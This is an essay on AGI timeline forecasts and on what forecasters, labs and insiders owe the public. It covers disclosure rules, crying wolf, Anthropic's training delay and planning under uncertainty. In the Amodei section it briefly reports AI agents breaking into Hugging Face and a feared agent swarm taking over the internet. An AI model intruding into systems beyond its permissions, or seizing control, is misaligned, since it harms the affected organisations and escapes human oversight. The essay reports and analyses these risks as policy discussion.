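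A company that must publish whatever it measures may decide to measure less. METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules could discourage developers from looking for risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Rules could also specify what companies must measure, so that they couldn't avoid bad results by not testing for them. In its 2025 advice on the US government's AI action plan, METR recommended measuring how far the leading American developers had automated their research.

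Reviewers could reveal more about the strength of hidden evidence without revealing its contents. METR could state how likely it thought a doubling was on the published evidence alone, and how likely after seeing everything. If the first figure were 60% and the second 80%, readers could calculate that the redacted evidence had multiplied the odds by

$$\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.6/0.4} \approx 2.7.$$

Readers would still have to trust METR's judgment, but they would know how much of its conclusion depended on evidence they couldn't see. A competitor would learn nothing about how Anthropic does its research.

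## What do people who say AGI is near owe to those who hear them?

Disclosure laws and outside reviews apply mostly to companies. But most people hear about AGI from an executive on a podcast, a newsletter or a friend who works in AI, and what they hear may persuade them to drop out of university or support a new law. No regulator checks what these people say, so a lot depends on what they think they owe their audience.

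### Reasons, and the danger of giving them

In 2024 the writer Kaj Sotala complained that many people were announcing very short timelines without explaining them. Listeners can test an explanation piece by piece. If someone predicts AGI in 2028 because METR's time horizons keep doubling, a listener can accept the trend and still doubt that METR's tasks resemble a real job. With only the date, the listener can do little except ask how many other clever people agree, and those people may all be relying on one another.

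Some forecasters keep their reasons private because they fear that sharing them would speed up dangerous work. A researcher might expect AGI soon because two existing techniques would work unusually well together, and saying so would invite a competitor to combine them. Others can also infer a secret from a plan whose stated reasons don't make sense. The United States justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, but the figures didn't support that claim. Soviet planners concluded that the Shuttle must have a secret use, and built a copy to be ready when they learned what it was. There was no secret use, but if there had been one, they might have worked it out.

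The danger of sharing a specific technical idea is a good reason to withhold it. But most of the case for short timelines rests on benchmark trends, revenue and the supply of chips, which are all public. A speaker can explain this evidence and say roughly how much of the forecast depends on private information. The speaker can also show the private information to someone both sides trust. If the speaker does neither, listeners can't tell whether the undisclosed reasons are too dangerous to share or don't exist.

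### Candour about interests

Jessica Taylor's essay "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019) argued that social and financial pressures were pushing people to predict early dates for AGI. Taylor wrote that companies attract money by seeming close to AGI, and that appeals to secrecy protect weak arguments from criticism. The essay cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the singularity within ten years.

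Critics objected to the word "scam", because a person can report a biased belief honestly. They also pointed out that a motive doesn't refute an argument and that one could write a similar essay about long timelines. Many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when inflated promises led to a collapse in funding, so they had a professional reason to sound cautious. Working for a nonprofit doesn't remove the problem either. Think tanks and universities sell guidance, which is easier to sell when a technology seems to hold great promise and great dangers.

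The critics were right that we can't work out when AGI will arrive from the motives of those predicting it. Six years later, one participant in the debate admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects, and said the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated AI. In 2019, a listener who dismissed every speaker with a stake in AI would have underrated it too.

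A speaker's interests matter because they affect how likely that person is to say "AGI is near" when it isn't. Speakers should therefore say whether they own shares in an AI company, are raising money for one or hope to promote a policy, and then give their argument. This helps listeners decide how much to trust the parts of the argument they can't check.

### A claim that can fail

Almost no outcome could prove the claim "AGI is coming soon" wrong. To be useful, the claim needs a definition of AGI, a probability and a date, and the speaker should say what would change the forecast.

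However, a precise definition can miss the event that matters. The philosopher Toby Ord forecasts "transformative AI", roughly meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific progress. He chose this loose threshold because it marks the deadline for preparing. A more precise threshold, such as AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs, draws attention to the last 1%, which people may keep for legal or personal reasons. One reader replied that people would argue for years about whether Ord's threshold had been reached, as they now argue about AGI.

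Speakers can meet both concerns by giving two forecasts, a precise one that others can check against what happens and a loose one to explain why listeners should care.

Speakers should say what would change their forecast. For example, a speaker might give a 30% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all remote jobs by the end of 2028, and add that this will fall to 15% if, by the end of 2027, no model can do half of Epoch AI's office tasks as well as an employee. If the speaker thinks models are as likely to fail this test as to pass it, a pass must raise the forecast to 45%, because the two possible forecasts must average 30%. A speaker would therefore be wrong to say that a strong result would bring AGI closer but a weak one would mean nothing.

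### When the date passes

Someone whose predicted date has passed should repeat the original claim, say whether it came true and, if it didn't, explain why. Listeners need to know whether AI is just a few months late or the reasoning for the prediction was wrong.

Forecasts that move forward with the calendar need special attention. Suppose someone says every year that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within two years. No single miss proves much. But if ten years pass without AGI, five separate two-year periods have gone by, and the chance of missing in all of them was

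$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%.$$

An honest forecaster would admit by then that something was wrong with the method.

The duty to correct predictions seems to punish people who make clear ones, since vague predictions never need correcting. Audiences can offset this by giving more credit to forecasters whose predictions are clear enough to be proved wrong. In December 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AGI was nowhere close. In 2023 he said that AI smarter than people could arrive in 5 to 20 years. Both statements were clear enough for anyone to see that he changed his mind, and by how much.

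Forecasters can owe a correction before the date they named arrives. The year in *AI 2027* was Daniel Kokotajlo's median when work on the scenario began, one of its writers later explained. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The group was open about its actual forecasts. Even so, a forecaster who puts a year in a title should expect to spend a long time explaining it, because, as Ord observes, most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

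### Crying wolf

In 2023 prominent AI scientists and company leaders warned that AI might cause human extinction. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who shared their concern, worried that the warnings had succeeded too early. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. He feared that by 2028 people would remember the alarm of 2023 as a bit silly, just when the risk was becoming serious and leaders needed to act. He advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew the date and it might well be decades off, but that preparation would take a long time.

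Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the subject had gone away. That reply looks good at the end of 2026, a year when AI helped solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Others answered that useful and apparently harmless AI could make people complacent, and progress in mathematics doesn't rule that out.

A different reply is that a warning can be right even if the event probably won't happen. If a warning costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, it is worth giving when the probability is above

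$$p = \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the warning, the warning is justified when the risk is above 1%. A 10% risk is far above that, so the warning would be right even though no disaster would follow nine times out of ten.

Speakers can lose credibility if their warning doesn't come true, and how much they lose depends on how they word it. Suppose listeners think it equally likely that a speaker's probability is sound and that the true chance is only 1%. The table shows how much they should trust the speaker if nothing happens by the date in the warning.

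| Warning | Chance of no disaster if the speaker is right | Chance of no disaster if the true risk is 1% | Trust in the speaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a 10% chance" | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| "There is a 90% chance" | 10% | 99% | 9% |

If AGI does not arrive soon, someone who honestly warned of a 10% chance loses almost none of their listeners' trust, while someone who believed 10% but said 90% to get attention will probably lose most of it.

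Exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive works only until the predicted date passes, and people with the same concern will need to be believed afterwards. This is a problem even though some campaigners may be right that hedged language doesn't lead to urgent political action, and that many people hear "10%" as either "no" or "yes".

It is less clear how often people have raised false alarms about AI. One AI safety advocate publicly asked for examples of specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none. The search did turn up proposals for strict rules that now look premature. One group wanted the rules to apply to models trained with at least 10²³ calculations, a level that a freely available Meta model had already passed without disaster. The public may remember such proposals as predictions, even though they weren't.

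A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years fixing the "Y2K bug", which threatened to cause computer errors when the year changed to 2000. When little went wrong, many people decided there had never been a problem. If governments slow AI down and AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, forecasters who named that year will face the same suspicion, unless they said in advance that their date assumed no slowdown.

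### Telling outsiders what insiders know

A person inside a company may learn that AGI is close when nobody outside can. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that the company must not keep this to itself. He estimated that companies usually announced a new ability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and the government closing the project.

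A few dozen people might then have to judge, in a hurry, whether the most powerful AI in the world was safe, while using it to build its successor. Nobody else could catch their mistakes, and even if they were right, they would have extraordinary power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would start a race that someone would win by neglecting safety. He changed his mind because he decided that the race was happening anyway and that foreign spies would learn the secret even if the public didn't. The US government kept the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, secret from Congress, but Soviet spies found out about it.

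He proposes that company heads promise not to develop AGI in secret. Once their models reached certain scores, companies would publish the results of their best internal systems and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. They would also publish their argument that the system was safe, and let their staff criticise it in public.

Kokotajlo accepts that criminals and rivals would learn some things sooner, and he is less confident in these specific measures than in the general argument. His comparison with the bomb is only one case, and a rival who knows that AGI exists may try harder to build it. But his plan doesn't require companies to publish their methods or release their models for anyone to copy. The public would learn how close AGI was, which is what people most need to know to prepare.

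### A request for brakes

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on AI that automates AI research. They warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities would outrun people's capacity to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such work. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* later listed 1,386. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company.

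The signatories asked for the ability to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, rather than for a slowdown itself, and they committed themselves to nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theory puzzle in its title to explain their position. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all might prefer that everyone slow down. People in that position can sincerely ask for a rule while doing what it would forbid.

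They can still do more than sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that companies should start designing the necessary arrangements voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

### Do Anthropic's actions match Amodei's words?

Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted external evaluators in every AI company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

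On 30 November he published a second essay, which proposed legislation and announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

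Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) put these measures into the AI Futures Project's model. The estimates below are medians with a lot of uncertainty. The milestones are a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (TED-AI).

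| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining six weeks late | Under way | 2 to 3 days for dangerous abilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model to improve later ones | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks for SAR and 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Amodei wants it in law | About 2 months for SAR and 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI |

The six weeks result in a delay of only a few days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the modeled delay is slightly too short. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new AI model. The estimates assume that companies keep to them throughout.

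Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's steps are small by comparison. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from disaster, waiting 14 days each time gains only 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

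The comparison leaves out how Anthropic plans to use the delay. The company said it delayed training mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, which means making it behave as its developers intend. If that work succeeds, the model could be safer even if the delay postpones AGI by only days. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also gave the company credit for other sacrifices, such as moving researchers away from making models more capable.

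The harder disagreement is about whether to stop alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider debate Anthropic wants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build AI first. The Trump administration makes a similar objection. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the argument that "the Chinese won't pause".

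Häggström answers that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. This is persuasive if stopping would cause a delay. If rivals are only a few months behind, Anthropic's withdrawal might gain a few months at most, and it would leave the lead to companies that may be less careful. Withdrawal might also shock governments into acting. Much of the argument depends on how likely that is, and nobody knows. Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

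Amodei also argues that a leading company can pull the others towards safer habits, which he calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this also speeds up the race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens his case for staying in front.

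Money is also at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay. One day's trading can't show why, but it gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

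Spending cautiously is consistent with predicting that AGI is near, and we should expect it from anyone who is unsure of the date. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* raised the question of whether Anthropic buys too little computing power for a company that expects AGI within a few years. Someone certain of the date would borrow heavily to buy chips. But if a purchase would pay for itself only if AGI arrives by 2027, a company that gives this a 60% chance would be accepting a 40% chance of ruin.

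Overall, Anthropic's conduct fits a belief that AI is dangerous and that only coordination can slow it much, but not a belief that Anthropic itself must slow down a great deal now. Amodei says the company would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Outsiders could test that promise only if he named the evidence that would convince him.

### Listeners with plans to make

People who hear that AGI is near may change what they study, how they save or where they work. Ord argues that they should plan for a wide range of dates. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. When Ord wrote, even Kokotajlo's forecast was spread across several US presidential terms: 28% for the term then under way, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. On that forecast, a person who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being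 wrong.

Long projects often survive this uncertainty. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving first. The book therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value. More generally, suppose a long project is worth $m$ times as much as a quick one if there is time to finish it, and nothing otherwise. If AGI has a probability $p$ of arriving too soon, the long project is better when

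$$m(1-p) > 1.$$

If a plan is worth three times as much as the alternative, it remains the better choice until the chance of being interrupted passes 67%. If it is worth only a quarter more, the limit is 20%.

Others reply that people trying to make AI safe should give early dates more weight than their probability alone suggests. If AGI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to help, so each extra person matters more. For example, safety researchers might have done a total of 2,000 years of work if AGI comes early and 20,000 if it comes late. If every doubling of that total helps equally, an extra year of work helps ten times as much in the early case. Even a 20% chance of early arrival then gets a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival.

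That reasoning gives people who work on AI risk a sound reason to concentrate on early dates, but it doesn't apply to a student nurse or someone saving for retirement, whose effort won't change how AGI turns out. They should also be careful about choices they can't reverse. Someone who empties a pension because they expect AGI to make money pointless takes a much bigger risk than someone who keeps saving. They will suffer badly if AGI comes in 2045, and perhaps also if it comes in 2028 and pushes down wages.

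Speakers who reorganise their lives around an early date for AGI should explain whether their reasons apply to their listeners. Giving a single year is poor advice, even when it is the speaker's honest median estimate. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is short enough to say in conversation, and it still gives listeners reason not to base all their plans on either date.

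### The same duties for people who say AGI is far away

Confidently saying that AGI is decades away can do as much harm as a false alarm. Ord compares officials who choose the most comfortable date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. People who give late dates should explain which obstacle they expect to last and why, since AI has already overcome several that sceptics named. They should declare their interests too, since a company may want to avoid regulation and a professor may have built a reputation on doubting the technology.

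They also have mistakes to correct. Most forecasters underestimated AI's recent progress in mathematics, and those who cited slow progress there as evidence for a late date should say how much they have changed their forecasts. Some have changed them. Ord notes that Ege Erdil's forecast for the automation of remote work has become earlier since 2023, while Kokotajlo's had become later when Ord wrote.

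Late forecasts are harder to check. We will know within about a year whether a forecast of AGI by 2027 was right, but if a forecast of 2045 is badly wrong, the error may not become obvious until AGI arrives, when it is too late to prepare. People who give late dates therefore owe their listeners some predictions that can be checked sooner. Someone whose median is 2045 could say what share of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index they expect AI to complete by the end of 2028, and what result would move their median to 2035.
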